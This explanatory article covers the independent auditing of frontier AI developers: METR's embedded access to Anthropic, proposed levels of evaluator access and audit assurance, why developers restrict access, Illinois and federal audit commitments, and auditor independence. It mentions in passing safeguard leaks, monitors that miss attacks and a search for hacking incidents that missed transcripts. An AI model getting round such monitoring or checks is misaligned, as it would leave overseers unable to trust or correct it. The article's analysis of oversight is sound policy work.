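On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get roughly the same access as its own risk team. 春夏冬 reports that the company still withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of its models' architecture. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can demand the removal of certain kinds of information and makes the final decision on what falls into those categories. METR can tell readers what access it had.

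### Levels of access and assurance

Saying that an independent expert tested a model can mean anything from three days of sending it questions to months inside the company. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to make it more precise.

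| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | White-box, including the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

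Charnock and colleagues count time as a third part of access. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, which left little time to design a new test or repeat a puzzling result. The biosecurity group SecureBio spent two months reviewing the chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report. 春夏冬 reports that SecureBio received the unredacted report and 110 more pages, and that Anthropic answered more than 70 of its questions.

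Even AL3 is designed for testing what a model can do. An evaluator could have the weights and plenty of time without learning whether the company's staff can copy those weights unnoticed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, instead propose auditing the whole company, including its security, its internal use of AI and how it makes decisions about safety. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves:

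- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- **AAL-3** takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted. Nobody can yet carry out such an audit.
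- **AAL-4** would rule out significant deception by the company. It is not yet feasible either.

METR relied partly on OpenAI's own statements when it evaluated GPT-5. *Progress Report* (2025) explains that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about the model, which made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. Such answers are easy to obtain and useful if they are true, but an auditor would have to compare them with the company's internal records to guard against false or mistaken ones.

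Brundage and colleagues also want every audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, because a change to a model can make the findings misleading within days or weeks. METR's October review covered the models Anthropic had in July, and Anthropic had released newer ones by the time the review appeared.

### Why developers restrict access

Developers have legitimate reasons not to open all their records. Someone with white-box access might steal the weights, and an evaluator who learns how the safeguards work could leak ways around them. Even the probabilities of possible next words can help an outsider work out a model's size. Training data and logs can contain private information about customers. Evaluators often work for several developers and may unintentionally carry what they learn from one to another. Supervising them also takes staff time.

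Charnock and colleagues think that safeguards used in other industries can probably deal with most of these problems. A developer can give evaluators temporary accounts, limit each person to the files they need and log what they open. It can also require them to read very sensitive documents on its premises. Confidentiality agreements add a legal penalty, and a single contact person can save staff time. Anthropic also separates its embedded METR team from the rest of METR, including people who work with Anthropic on other projects.

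Technical methods can let an evaluator study a model or dataset without receiving a copy. Structured access lets evaluators run certain white-box tests through an API while the weights stay with the developer. Secure enclaves (protected computing environments) can let evaluators analyze data without receiving a copy of it, but they still need to become more efficient for very large computations.

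The right way to protect confidential information during an audit depends on what the auditor is checking. To find out whether a test leaked into the training data, an auditor could send the developer the test and get back only the number of matches. This would protect users' privacy and the developer's trade secrets, but the auditor would still need to confirm that the search covered all the data. Anthropic's own search for hacking incidents, for example, missed some transcripts, apparently unintentionally. Withholding the architecture from METR is easier to justify, since METR probably doesn't need it to judge whether monitoring works.

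### Required and promised audits

Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, when developers will probably have replaced their current models several times.

Federal commitments are due sooner but are voluntary. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to form internal safety teams, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards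 to measure the companies against.

The value of these audits will depend on what the auditors can examine. An auditor who checks only that a company has a monitoring policy and follows it could approve a monitor that misses most attacks.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with excellent access can still hesitate to criticise a company that pays it or can end that access. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent enough and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

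METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of research speed, although Anthropic provided free use of its models. The October review was critical, even though Anthropic could have vetoed it. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions before publication. This is some evidence of independence, but readers can't know how many critical reviews a company has blocked, and a reviewer who expects a veto may soften its criticism.

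Direct payment creates a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models and safeguards, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic would prefer funding from a pooled fund or government in the long run, but neither source exists yet.

Brundage and colleagues propose requiring auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They recommend standard contracts, which would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. They also want an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and so have a professional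 interest in the growth of auditing, though the proposals would also restrict those organisations.

A legal duty like the one in Illinois would address part of Gyges's objection, because a developer can't lawfully cancel an audit that the state requires. It would do less about the conflict of interest if the developer could still choose and pay the auditor.
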